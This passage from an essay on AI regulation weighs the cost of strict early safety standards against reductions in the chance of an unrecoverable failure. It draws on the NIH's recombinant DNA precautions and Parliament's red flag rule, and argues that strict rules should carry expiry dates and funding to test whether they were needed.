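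Whether early strictness is worth its cost depends on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose a stricter standard costs $50 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a major failure from 2% to 1%. It pays for itself if such a failure would cost more than $5 trillion, which an unrecoverable one surely would. If it only cuts the chance from 0.002% to 0.001%, the failure would have to cost $5,000 trillion, or about 40 times the world's yearly output. Some people would put the loss of humanity's future even higher. But if the possible loss is treated as unlimited, the same reasoning justifies any restriction against any imaginable danger, including dangers that the restriction itself creates.

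Officials can usually relax a standard that proves too strict, as the NIH did within a few years, but they can't correct one that was too lax after an unrecoverable failure. Strictness is therefore the safer mistake, but less so if it pushes development towards less careful companies or countries, or if people die waiting for something that AI would have helped to discover. Its advantage also depends on officials relaxing the rules when they prove unnecessary. The NIH had scientists testing whether its precautions were needed, while Parliament had no comparable process for the red flag rule. A strict early standard for AI is easier to defend if it has an expiry date and a budget for finding out whether it was needed.
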